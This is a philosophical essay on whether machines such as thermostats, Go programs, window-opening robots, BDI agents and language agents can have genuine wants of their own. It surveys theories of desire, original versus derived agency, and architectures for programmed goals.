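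The distinction separates two easily confused questions about machines. A robot could want a cool room in the behavioural sense, and perhaps have a reason for opening the window, even though it wouldn't benefit from a cooler room. Whether a machine could also be genuinely attracted to something depends on what attraction is. Mogensen thinks it involves positive emotion, which might be unconscious. He discusses Shelly Kagan's thought experiment about a planet of robots that have no conscious experience. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother runs up and begs for its life. Kagan thinks it would be wrong to go ahead because the robots are agents with preferences. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks we are responding to the robots' emotions. Having goals doesn't seem to be enough to prompt our sympathy, since a company can have goals too and people don't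 feel sorry for it when a court breaks it up.

It is very hard to imagine a desperate mother who feels nothing, so we may be imagining the feelings that Kagan told us to leave out. Mogensen gives the case only limited weight for this reason. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that we should still treat sentience as a requirement for welfare. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing theories of which desires are genuine give the wrong result in particular cases, and offers two new theories. On both, AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. Someone who accepts either theory and grants that a machine has desires therefore can't dismiss its welfare just on the ground that machines are incapable of genuine desire.

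### The three machines compared

We may not have to pick one effect of wanting as essential. Functionalists such as David Lewis have treated a desire as an inner state that plays enough of the usual roles in causing action, pleasure, attention and judgement. "Enough" is vague, so there will be borderline cases. The window robot acts as if it wanted a cool room, but it shows no sign of pleasure and doesn't judge that coolness is good. A functionalist could reasonably say that it partly wants the room to be cool, and that there is no further fact to discover. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, wanting is a matter of what drives learning from reward, so applying the theory to machines requires a closer look at how they learn.

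The table gives each theory's verdict on the machines as described. Where a theory doesn't specify how it applies to machines, the table gives the verdict that seems to follow most naturally.

| Theory | What wanting requires | Thermostat | Go program | Window robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Being disposed to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true | Only if its reading counts as a belief | Yes | Yes |
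| Interpretationism | Behaviour that wants explain better than physics or design does | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | The thing wanted seems good in some way | No | Probably not | Only if an outcome can seem good to it |
| Feeling | Being disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure | No | No | No, unless it has feelings |
| Need, for Hunter | Lacking something needed to be a good thing of one's kind | Yes, when it is dirty | Yes, when its computer is slow | Yes, when its battery is low |
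| Need, for Boden | Having needs that make things matter | No | No | No |
| McShea's field | A smaller process that a larger field contains and directs | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly |
| Desire homuncularism | Parts that themselves care | No | No | No, unless its parts care |
| Functionalism | Enough of the usual causes and effects of wanting | No | Borderline | Borderline |

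## Whether a want put there by a designer can be the machine's own

On several of these theories, the window robot wants a cool room. But an engineer typed in its target temperature, so a sceptic can grant that there is a want and still deny that it is the robot's own. On this view, when the robot opens a window, the engineer is opening it with the robot, as she might with a long pole.

### Original and derived agency

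A thing has derived agency if it has agency only through the aims of whoever made it or uses it. If its agency is its own, it has original agency. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, notes that arguments against original agency in machines generally have the same form:

1. An original agent must have a certain property.
2. No machine can have that property.
3. So no machine can be an original agent.

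It is hard to find a property that agents clearly need and machines clearly lack. Agents need to be able to affect the world, for example, but machines can do that. Machines have no parents, but it is doubtful that an agent needs any.

This problem is different from the better-known problem of original intentionality, which is about meaning. The word "window" on a page is about windows only because people use it that way, and John Searle argued that a computer's symbols also get their meaning from people. Someone could grant that the robot's temperature reading is about the room regardless of how people use it, but still hold that the robot pursues only its engineer's aims.

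*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, where Berkich teaches, illustrates the problem with two inventions of a paranoid survivalist called Ted. One uses strings and pulleys to fire a gun at anyone who opens his door. The other is an armed robot, R2D3, which checks faces against a database of friends and adds anyone it sees Ted talking to normally at the door. When a substitute postman comes, R2D3 kills him without malfunctioning. Whichever device had killed him, we would send Ted to a secure hospital, and we would dismantle the device only to prevent more deaths. The paper concludes that R2D3's agency is as derivative as that of the strings. It then argues more generally that anything somebody designed and programmed has only derived agency, and that since somebody must design and program every machine, no machine can be an agent in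 its own right.

The example shows who is responsible for the death, which is a separate question from whether R2D3 is an agent. If Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers and it had killed the postman, we would blame Ted, but the dog would still have attacked because it wanted to. Köhler (2020) points out in *Instrumental Robots* that people can use simple agents, such as animals, as instruments. R2D3 could therefore be both Ted's instrument and an agent. The claim that designed things have only derived agency needs other support, such as a property that agents need and designed things cannot have.

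### Baker's argument that computers can't act

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, proposes such a property.

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. Nothing can form intentions without a first-person perspective of an irreducible kind.
3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Berkich points out that step 3 must mean machines could never have this perspective, since Baker concludes that computers can't act, not just that they don't act yet.

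Baker treats step 1 as a matter of definition. She follows Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that intending something means being disposed to think and endorse a thought such as "I shall do A". The thinker doesn't have to put the thought into words, so someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without ever telling herself that she will.

Step 2 depends on what is special about "I". Baker gives the example of J. Johnson, a multimillionaire who loses his memory when kidnappers hit him on the head, and who then becomes a sheep farmer in Vermont. When he reads about the missing millionaire, he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Later he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed, so he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can have either belief without the other, a belief about "J. Johnson" can't replace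 a belief about "I". This is what Baker means by calling the first-person perspective irreducible.

Intentions seem to work the same way. If the farmer reads that J. Johnson ought to go home to New York, he may agree and still stay with his sheep. Baker adds that every intention involves beliefs about oneself. Woodrow Wilson could not have intended to make the world safe for democracy if he had believed that his own future was fixed whatever he intended.

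Baker's main reason for step 3 is that no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was the killer. People do make this leap, but in such varied conditions that Baker thinks looking for rules that govern it is futile. She argues that computers can do only what rules can specify, so nobody could program a computer to make the leap, let alone to have its first thought about itself.

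She also argues that a computer's "I" is only a name. A bottle of poison may be labelled "Don't drink me", but the bottle isn't thinking about itself. A woman who complains of heartburn may really be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about who is having it. Suppose a computer, Q, answers questions about itself and another computer, R. It tells them apart when it uses their names, but whenever it uses "I", it answers as if it were R. Baker thinks a self-conscious being could not make this mistake.

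If the argument works, then, as Baker concludes, computers can't lie, try to avoid mistakes, be malevolent, or even make assertions or promises.

But Q's mistake shows only that Q lacks a first-person perspective. We would need a further reason to think that every possible computer must use "I" as Q does. And the argument about rules shows at most that a machine could not infer a first-person perspective from third-person facts. Children don't infer one either, but come to have it as their brains develop. Perhaps a program could produce such a perspective in the way that genes help to produce a child's, without the machine inferring it.

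### Berkich's replies

Berkich thinks that Baker asks too much of agents and takes too narrow a view of machines. On Davidson's account, someone acts with an intention if a pro attitude and a belief cause the act in the right way, and this doesn't require the thought "I shall do it". Baker could answer that the belief is itself first-personal, because someone who opens a window to cool the room must believe that she herself will cool it by doing so. Berkich replies that the belief must be about the agent, but that an agent can represent itself without being self-conscious or thinking of itself as "I".

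Suppose the window robot has a floor plan on which a dot marks its own position. J. Johnson could look at a map with a dot labelled "J. Johnson" and not know which way to walk. But the robot doesn't have to work out which thing on the plan it is, because its sensors move the dot and the dot guides its wheels.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that first-person thoughts are essential even to human action. Suppose François believes that François is about to be shot but will be safe if he ducks, and wants François not to be shot. These beliefs and this desire seem to explain why he ducks. The obvious objection is that they do so only if François also knows that he is François. But if a direct connection between a representation and a movement can replace this knowledge in the robot, perhaps it can in people too.

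Berkich also argues that a caveman with a sabre-toothed tiger behind him has no time to think "I shall climb this tree". This argument is less convincing, because Baker requires only a disposition to think the thought, and having a disposition takes no time.

The rest of Berkich's reply concerns programming. He describes a wind-up toy car whose route depended on which notched plastic disk a child put into it. On his reading, Baker treats every computer as a more complicated version of this car, and every programmer as someone who cuts notches. But we can imagine a car that has an echo-locator and cuts its own notches when it meets obstacles. It might also adjust them by trial and error, or keep the disks that work and make altered copies of them. Engineers have built programs that do the equivalent of all this, and programs that write other programs. So not all of a machine's information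 has to come from its programmer.

This refutes the idea that a machine can contain only what somebody put there. It does less to answer Baker on the first person, because Oedipus's trouble was not that all his facts came from one source. A machine with better sensors may just have more facts of the kind that, according to Baker, never compel the leap to the first person. *Baker's Argument*, also from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, accepts that part of her case remains. A programmer may be unable to write a first-person perspective, but whether one could result from any series of small, precise steps is a separate question. Nobody knows the answer, though the paper grants a presumption that it could not.

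Berkich's most useful example is a more modest one, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told the rovers where to go, but they mapped the ground, compared routes for obstacles and slopes, and followed the one they selected. Berkich thinks this comes close to forming the crudest sort of intention, though he grants that we would still have to show that a computer can have attitudes such as beliefs. (Davidson himself denied that even animals have beliefs.) A sceptic can also easily reply that, even if the rovers chose the route, they were following it to a destination set by mission control.

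### The dog and its bone

Baker later divided the first-person perspective into two stages. In *Human Persons as Social Entities*, she says that human infants and many other mammals have a rudimentary perspective, a capacity for intentional behaviour that requires no concepts. People develop a robust perspective, the ability to conceive of oneself as oneself, when they learn a language. In a passage that Berkich quotes, Baker gives a dog's reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there". The dog reasons from its own point of view without having a concept of itself.

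In 1981 Baker allowed that dogs do things intentionally in a weak sense, but denied that they could form the thoughts that full agency requires. Her later concession matters because, if a dog can be what she came to call a minimal agent without thinking "I", then step 2 of her argument doesn't hold for minimal agency, and the same may be true of a robot. Pacherie observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action have difficulty accounting for simpler forms of agency, and Baker's early argument is an example.

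Baker holds, however, that even the rudimentary perspective requires consciousness, so a robot that felt nothing would not have one. She also thinks that only beings with a robust perspective can be rational agents, by which she means beings that can deliberate, rank their goals and try to resolve conflicts among them. On her view, neither the dog nor the window robot is a rational agent.

Some of Baker's other later remarks give more support to the idea that machines could be agents. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, she accepts that the first-person perspective may well have evolved by natural selection. Our ancestors presumably did not deduce "I" from a list of facts, so a thing can come to have the perspective without following a rule for reaching it. The lack of such rules therefore can't show that no machine could have it. Baker also denied that artefacts have a lower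 status as objects just because people make them for a purpose. That claim concerns what artefacts are, not whether they can act, but it removes one reason for thinking that a designed thing can't be an agent.

### Wolf's robot

Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, describes a robot that seems human in every way, but its programmer determines its values, thoughts and choices. The robot may choose what it does, but only because someone programmed it to choose that way. Wolf calls it "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer. She thinks it would be irrational to resent the robot or be grateful to it, and that we should regard it as a mechanic regards a car. Her larger question is whether we should regard people this way if something determined everything they did.

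Wolf's programmer remains connected to the robot and programs its responses from day to day, or even moment to moment. As the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi discussion of Wolf points out, this person is an operator, like someone who steers a submersible through its cameras. The operator acts through the robot in everything it does, so resentment makes sense as long as it is directed at the operator. This is a clear case of derived agency, but it differs from ordinary programming, in which the programmer writes and installs the code and then leaves the machine to run.

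After that, the robot's aims and the programmer's can differ. Suppose the programmer meant to set the window robot to 21 degrees but typed 12. The robot will keep chilling the room even when everyone in it is cold, although neither the programmer nor anyone else wants it to. This doesn't prove that the robot has a want, since a clock that runs fast also does something nobody wants, and hardly any theory of desire would credit the clock with one. But if the robot does want the room to be at 12 degrees, the want must be its own, because nobody else has it.

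### The parity reply

Wolf complains that the robot isn't in ultimate control of its values. The same seems true of people. Nobody chooses their genes, their parents or the first things they want. When a child grows old enough to criticise her wants, she has to do it with other wants and beliefs, most of which she didn't choose either. If a want belonged to whatever produced it, nobody would have any wants of their own. Sebo's warning against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans is a version of this reply.

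Some philosophers, such as Robert Kane, require more. In a passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, Kane says people have free will if at least some of their goals ultimately originate with them and depend on them to continue. The window robot lacks this power. But the power can't be what makes a want one's own, because a baby's hunger would fail that test, as would many adult wants. Kane requires it only for some of a person's goals.

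A better objection is that genes and upbringing are not much like a designer. Nobody planned what the person at the window would want, whereas the engineer gave the robot its target to suit her customers. But for many generations, breeders selected sheepdogs that were keen to herd, and did so for human purposes. Yet when a young sheepdog strains to get at a flock, it is the dog that wants to herd the sheep, not the breeders, who may be long dead, or the farmer, who may want it to sit still.

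The ethics of robot servants also depends on whether an implanted want can be the robot's own. Petersen (2007) argues that we may engineer robots to serve us, even if they are persons. According to Petersen, the few others who have discussed this tend to think either that such robots could never matter morally in themselves or that making them do our chores would be slavery. If a robot's desire to do the laundry really belonged to its engineer, we couldn't ask whether the engineer had wronged the robot by giving it that desire.

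### Wants that somebody implanted

People distrust wants that others have implanted. Suppose a fan manufacturer pays a surgeon to alter the person at the window while she sleeps. She used to like warm rooms, but she wakes up caring more about cool air than about anything else. Her sister came to love cool air just as much over many summers in a stuffy attic. The two women now have the same wants and act on them in the same way. Most of us would call the sister's want her own, but would hesitate to say the same of the patient's.

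*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) discusses how manipulation cases are used against accounts of free will like Harry Frankfurt's, on which a person's freedom depends only on her psychological structure when she acts. Roughly, Frankfurt thought that people act freely when they want to act on the desire that moves them. The surgeon could have arranged for this too, by making the patient glad that she loves cool air. If she is still not free, her freedom must depend on more than her present state.

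Perhaps it matters how the surgeon's patient came to have her want. If a small stroke had changed her in the same way, the want would seem just as alien to her, although nobody had designed it. We seem to be disturbed because the change overrode what she already cared about and gave her no chance to object. A new robot had no earlier wants for its engineer to override, so in this respect it is more like a newborn than like the surgeon's patient.

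A case from the philosopher Alfred Mele is closer to the robot's. A goddess puts together a fertilised egg, atom by atom, because she knows it will grow into a man who does a certain thing thirty years later. He grows up in the ordinary way, thinks the matter over, and does it. Philosophers disagree about whether he acts freely, but even those who say he doesn't would find it odd to say that he never wanted to do it and only the goddess did.

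Present control also matters. If the surgeon's patient can weigh her love of cool air against her sister's cold, and sometimes leaves the window shut, the want works in her much as her other wants do. If she opens it whatever else she cares about, the want is more like a compulsion. But the sister's want could also be a compulsion, so control doesn't explain why we judge the two women differently.

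The ability to revise a want may better explain what makes it one's own. In Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", which Cyr discusses, treatment for a brain tumour leaves the narrator unable to enjoy anything. Years later, doctors give him a prosthesis modelled on the brains of thousands of dead men, and at first he likes almost everything. He then gains control over his likings and has to decide what to enjoy. He did not choose the likings he started with, but if he settles on a piece of music and still loves it years later, it would be strange to say that the love belongs to the doctors.

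Still, an agent can own a want in some sense without being able to revise it. A cat can't reconsider its hunger, yet the hunger is the cat's. There seem to be a weak and a strong sense in which a want can be an agent's own. In the weak sense, the want is a state of the agent that guides what the agent does. In the strong sense, the agent must also be able to examine the want in light of other things it cares about, and keep or drop it as a result. If the window robot wants a cool room at all, the want is its own only in the weak sense, because the robot can't question its target. The surgeon's patient can make her new want her own in the strong sense by examining and keeping it, if the surgeon has left her enough of her old concerns to examine it with.

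### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do whatever we knew how to order it to do, but could not originate anything. If this is true of all machines, a machine can want only what we know how to tell it to want. In a 1950 passage that Berkich quotes, Alan Turing answered that we could program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to program an adult's. He said that only the machine's less fundamental rules would change, so fixed rules could still govern everything it does. He compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States.

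This is a good answer to Lovelace, because a teacher need not know how to write down what a pupil learns. But the sceptic can reply that the teacher is now the source of the machine's aims. The Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi text argues that machines shaped by reward, punishment or directed evolution derive their agency from the people who shaped them. It adds that if a machine surprises its designer, only the designer deserves praise. Surprise is weak evidence of agency, since dice surprise us too. But if the claim about teachers were right, children and sheepdogs would have no agency of their own either, because parents reward and punish their children, and breeders directed the evolution of sheepdogs.

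### List on free will in AI

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets conditions for free will that don't mention who made the system. A system meets them if we have good explanatory reasons to think that it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. List argues that people could not have free will either if it required control over everything that had shaped their preferences. Judges don't require such control when they hold somebody to a contract.

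List argues that a program can meet the condition about alternatives even if it always does the same thing in the same state. He says it lacks alternatives only if we describe its state in full detail, down to every logic gate. If we describe the program in terms of what it believes and wants, many detailed states fit the description, and they may lead to different acts, so it has alternatives at that level.

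A state controls an act if the system would not have acted without that state and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. The robot's target temperature meets both conditions. If the target had been 30 degrees, the robot would have left the window shut, and with a target of 21 it would open the window on any similar afternoon.

List denies that a thermostat or a simple chess computer has free will, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. The window robot may fail for the same reason. A system whose behavior is too complicated to explain without mentioning choice would be a better candidate. It would not have to be conscious or always active. List suggests that a system that waits for prompts may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He thinks moral responsibility would require more, including a capacity for moral thought.

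These conditions concern how a system's states lead to its acts, not how it came to have those states, so a machine might make real choices even though an engineer gave it its goals. But the surgeon's patient and her sister could both meet all the conditions, so the conditions don't distinguish between them.

### Aims that nobody wrote

The window robot supports the sceptic's case because an engineer typed in its goal. Systems that learn are harder cases. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself. Köhler argues that it counts as an agent on a functionalist view because it has states that represent the board, a state of aiming to win, and the capacity to choose moves accordingly. Its makers chose winning as its goal, but they did not write out how it plays and could not have listed in advance what it would try to achieve in the middle of a game. Another system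 might acquire aims that its makers had not considered.

Somebody must design and program even these machines, but only in the sense that somebody must design the process by which they learn. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that the designer supplied a machine's aims to conclude that its agency is merely derived. That claim is false of aims that the makers neither wrote nor foresaw, so the argument that began with Ted's robot fails in those cases. The point about Wolf's operator still holds. If someone makes each of a machine's choices as it comes up, the agency is that person's, however the machine learned to carry the choices out.

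If machines lack a first-person perspective because no programmer could write one, Baker's third premise has little bearing on a system that learned its abilities. But if they lack one because no series of small, precise steps could produce it, learning makes no difference, because a trained program still works in such steps. Nobody has shown whether such steps could produce a first-person perspective. Even if they can't, Baker's own example of the dog suggests that this would rule out only the more sophisticated kind of agency.

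To count as a want, a learned state would have to function as one. It isn't enough that nobody intended the state, since a program may pick up a habit that its makers never foresaw and that serves no aim. Fred Dretske thought it also matters whether the state came to function as a want through learning or through design.

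## Goals written into a program

The most literal way to program a want is to write down the goal and make the program act on it. But engineers could make the window robot behave in similar ways using programs that are very different inside. The simplest is a fixed rule, which links a sensor reading directly to a movement. A difference engine compares the present situation with a stored description of another situation and acts to remove the differences. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software keeps separate records of the current situation, the goals to bring about, and the actions already chosen. A language agent stores its goals as sentences in a file and uses a large language model to work out how to act on them.

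These designs can be hard to tell apart while the window opens easily. They differ more when it jams.

| Design | What it stores | What happens on each cycle | What happens when the window jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A threshold and a movement | If the reading is above the threshold, the arm pushes | The arm goes on pushing |
| Difference engine | A description of a cool room, and methods for cooling rooms | It compares the room with the description and applies a method | It applies another method |
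| BDI software | Beliefs, desires, intentions and a library of plans | It updates its beliefs, chooses an intention and carries out one step | It records the jam, then keeps or drops the plan, depending on how firmly it is committed |
| Language agent | Sentences about its aims and observations | The language model reads the relevant sentences and writes or revises a plan | It adds a sentence about the jam, and the model can write a new plan |

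### A rule with no goal behind it

In Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a robot rolls forward, sweeps a camera around, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the picture passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But if a grey projector in a room produces a blue hologram, the robot fires through the hologram every time it enters, and never at the projector. If we fit its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens.

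A person who had never heard of holograms might also fire at one, so the robot's doing so doesn't show that it has no goal. The stronger evidence is that it still fires at the hologram after Alexander gives it human-level intelligence in a separate module and teaches it how projectors work. Nothing it learns can affect the rule. O'Brien's bee would likewise fly towards the nectar whatever evidence it had of a barrier. The module might even watch the robot's behaviour, decide that it was on a mission against blue, and feel ashamed of its failures. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If a government department built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, that goal was the department's, and the robot's code contains only the rule.

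In the comments on Alexander's essay, Wei Dai described another robot that behaves in the same way but has something like a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative value to blue cells. If an engineer changed the prediction for one cell, so that the robot expected shooting it to achieve nothing, the robot would no longer have any use for shooting it. Dai found it unclear what the robot wants in the real world, because the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. That may not mean the robot wants nothing, since a child can want to meet a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist.

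*The Fox and the Crow*, a lecture on computational logic, raises the question of whether even a simple vacuum cleaner has a goal. The machine moves back and forth between two places and sucks if the floor beneath it is dirty. Its program contains no description of a clean floor. If its motor lost suction, it would keep passing over the same dirt until its battery ran out.

### Minsky's difference engine

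In *Intentions and Goals*, a section of *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Marvin Minsky points out that defining a goal as something one wants to achieve is circular, because we then have to define wanting. He tries to avoid this circularity by describing machinery. He suggests that something seems to have a goal when it has an aim, resourcefulness and persistence. The aim is a description of a possible situation, along with an ability to recognise how the present one differs from it. Resourcefulness means having methods that may reduce those differences, and persistence means continuing to apply them.

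Minsky based his difference engine on the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. In Minsky's simplified version, the program lists the differences between the present situation and the one described, picks the most serious, and applies a technique designed for that kind of difference. If this makes things worse, the program goes back and applies another technique. Each difference also becomes a subgoal. For example, Joan is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York tomorrow. The differences include the 200 miles she has to travel and her unfinished presentation. To travel the 200 miles, she may have to get to an airport, which creates smaller differences, and so on down to things she can do directly.

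A window robot built this way would store a description of a room at 21 degrees and a list of methods for lowering the temperature. If the window jammed, the room would still differ from the description, so the robot would try the next window or the fan. But suppose the window has stuck slightly open and will come free only if the robot first pulls it shut. Pulling it shut makes the room warmer, so the robot undoes that step and never frees the window. A difference engine on its own can't plan several steps ahead, so it can't accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, which Minsky calls a severe limitation. This limits how well the robot can pursue a goal, but it doesn't show that the robot has none, since a toddler may be no better at planning.

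Minsky had already argued in *Intentions*, a page of *The Society of Mind* (1986), that having a goal requires a stored description of the outcome. A ball rolling down a slope has no goal by this standard, because it contains no description of the bottom, even though it seems to look for ways round obstacles. Builder, Minsky's name for a simple process that stacks blocks, rebuilds its tower whenever somebody knocks it down. Minsky thinks we shouldn't say that Builder wants a tower unless it also contains something like an image or description of one.

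Yet on the same page he calls it "futile" to ask whether difference engines really want anything. His reason is that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed how to predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference engine that reduces its own energy. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about Builder. The robot contains its target temperature, and changing it would change what the robot does, whereas the description of a low-energy state is only in the physicist's calculation. So by Minsky's own test, the robot and the ball differ regardless of who is watching.

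Minsky admits that his account leaves out the joy of success and the distress of failure, and he doubts that any single idea could cover everything we call wanting. So someone who thinks wanting requires feeling will regard a difference engine as, at best, a good model of the other parts of wanting.

### Belief-desire-intention software

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses an air traffic system then under test at Sydney airport to explain why a program might need records of beliefs, desires and intentions. The system has many goals at once, and they can conflict. It may have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also getting as many as possible through the runway. It needs beliefs to store what it has learned, because it receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some times. It needs desires, meaning information about which outcomes matter and how much, to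 choose between conflicting goals.

The program needs intentions because the wind may change while it is choosing a plan or carrying it out. If it chose again after every change, it could spend too much of its time calculating. If it completed every plan, it would carry out some that no longer made sense. Storing its current choice as an intention lets it reconsider only when something important has changed. This is an engineering version of Bratman's point that intentions resist reconsideration.

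In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque set out when an agent should give up a goal. They define an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it achieves the goal, learns that the goal is impossible, or finds that the goal is no longer relevant.

Suppose engineers build the window robot with BDI software. Its desires are for the room to be quiet and at 21 degrees, and for its battery to stay charged. It already intends to keep the right-hand window shut until four o'clock, because someone beside it is on the phone. The robot then runs a loop like the one Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*.

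1. It updates its beliefs. The room is at 27 degrees, the street is cooler, and both windows are shut.
2. It generates options. It could open either window, turn on the fan, or go to its charger.
3. It filters the options, removing any that it believes are impossible or that conflict with its existing intentions. This rules out the right-hand window.
4. It adopts an intention to cool the room by opening the left-hand window, and takes a plan from its library: drive to the window, release the latch, push.
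5. It carries out the next step of the plan.
6. It checks what has changed, reconsiders if necessary, and begins again.

When the robot pushes the left-hand window and it doesn't move because it has jammed, the robot's response depends on which of Rao and Georgeff's kinds of commitment the engineers have chosen. A blindly committed robot rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so it goes on pushing. A single-minded robot accepts that the window has jammed and gives up on opening it, but still intends to cool the room, so it turns to the fan. An open-minded robot would also stop trying to cool the room if its desires changed, for instance because everyone had gone home and a cool room no longer mattered. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, the robot should give up the goal of opening the window, which is now impossible, but keep the goal of cooling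 the room, since it can still do that.

The goal's form matters as much as the commitment. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures* (2020), distinguish goals "to do" something from goals "to be" in some state. Suppose a thunderstorm cools the room while the robot is still struggling with the latch. If its goal is for the room to be cool, it will stop as soon as it believes the room is cool. If its goal is to open the window, a change in its beliefs about the temperature won't make it stop. Most programming languages for such systems support only one of these kinds of goal. A goal to open the window is not much of an advance on the blue robot's rule, because it doesn't represent what opening the window is for.

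De Silva and colleagues also describe maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged, which might become active when the charge drops below 20 per cent. These are more like hunger than a plan to buy lunch, because they remain after each success and produce new goals when needed.

In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance. If nobody has written a plan that uses the fan, the robot can't invent one. Machine learning might remove this limit and also let a system acquire new desires. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that add machine learning to BDI systems or similar ones, and found that 81 of them use it to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. They call the work on desires "vastly underexplored". Their table lists fifteen systems that use learned models to represent desires, although their text counts only six. Most of the fifteen store desires as vectors, which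 are lists of numbers inside a neural network, so an engineer can't read them the way she could read a target temperature. Several of the fifteen represent other agents' desires rather than the system's own.

None of the 98 papers used machine learning to generate options. Agiollo and Omicini suspect that researchers avoid this step because learned models are unreliable, and a language model might invent irrelevant options. In two of the latest systems, a person supplies the desires in conversation, and conventional software finds plans to satisfy them. Researchers have therefore done much more to help these machines learn about the world and how to achieve goals than to help them acquire goals.

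### Aims kept as sentences

In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville whose residents are language agents. Each starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records, in English sentences, what the resident observes and stores them in a "memory stream". A language model then rates the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in its plans.

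Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of mind, agents like this one have beliefs and desires. The best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the memory stream beginning "You desire that". The sentence about the party disposed the resident to act in ways that would bring about a party if its other records were accurate, which is what Stalnaker's theory requires. An interpretationist would find it hard to explain, without mentioning the party, why the resident had so many conversations in one day.

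The argument also applies to theories about an agent's internal states. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are states that have meanings, cause things, and largely behave as we would expect from everyday psychology. The sentences in the memory stream have meanings and affect what the resident does, and we can predict its behaviour by reading them. Fodor thought that people think in an inner code, a "language of thought". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that English is the language of thought for these agents.

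Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow for exceptions, such as the feeling-based theory of desire if machines can't be conscious. Psychofunctionalists define a desire by the role that scientific psychology finds it plays in humans, and may deny that anything built so differently from us could have one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent, so their argument relies heavily on the file and the program around the model.

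Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an awkward comparison with fiction. A novelist invents characters with detailed beliefs and desires, works out what each would do at every stage, and writes it down. If the resident of Smallville wants a party, it seems that the novel's characters should have wants too. They answer with the example of a marionette, whose movements could fit any pattern of wants. We don't credit it with wants, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The novelist's characters lack wants for the same reason. They suggest that a company does too, because when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer has to file the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

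This reply is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open whether the language model is the resident's puppeteer. If the model has beliefs about what this character would do next, the resident fails the test just as the novelist's characters do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could say that the model is part of the resident, since they compare it to a cerebral cortex, and a person's cortex is not their puppeteer. The comparison is a little strained, because one model can write the plans of every resident in town. If the model has no beliefs, it isn't a puppeteer, and the objection fails. But then the beliefs would have to belong to the whole system, including the file and the program, even though the model does most of the thinking.

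### McDermott's warning about labels

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complains about programmers who give parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He says such names beg the question and can mislead everyone, starting with the programmer. He recommends calling the part "G0034" instead and seeing whether programmers can still convince anyone that it does what the old name implied. Mitchell (2021) quotes this passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, McDermott also thought the General Problem Solver should have been named "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

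Mitchell finds the same habit decades later, for example in a remark by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players. She grants that researchers may use such language only as shorthand, but thinks it can affect how even experts see their systems.

McDermott's test is fair, and some written goals do well on it. Suppose we replace every label in the difference engine with a meaningless code, so that the number 21 is called G0034. A stranger who read the program could still work out what the number was for, because the program compares it with the sensor reading, acts while the two differ, changes methods when one fails, and stops when the two match. If she changed 21 to 26, the robot would let the room get warmer, although its beliefs about the room would be the same. She would have good grounds for calling G0034 a goal. She would have no such grounds if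 the program only displayed the number on a screen, whatever its programmer had called it.

The blue robot has no stored goal to relabel. A BDI goal to open the window doesn't do very well either, because under a meaningless name it is just a code that starts a series of movements, and the stranger might reasonably call it a command rather than a goal.

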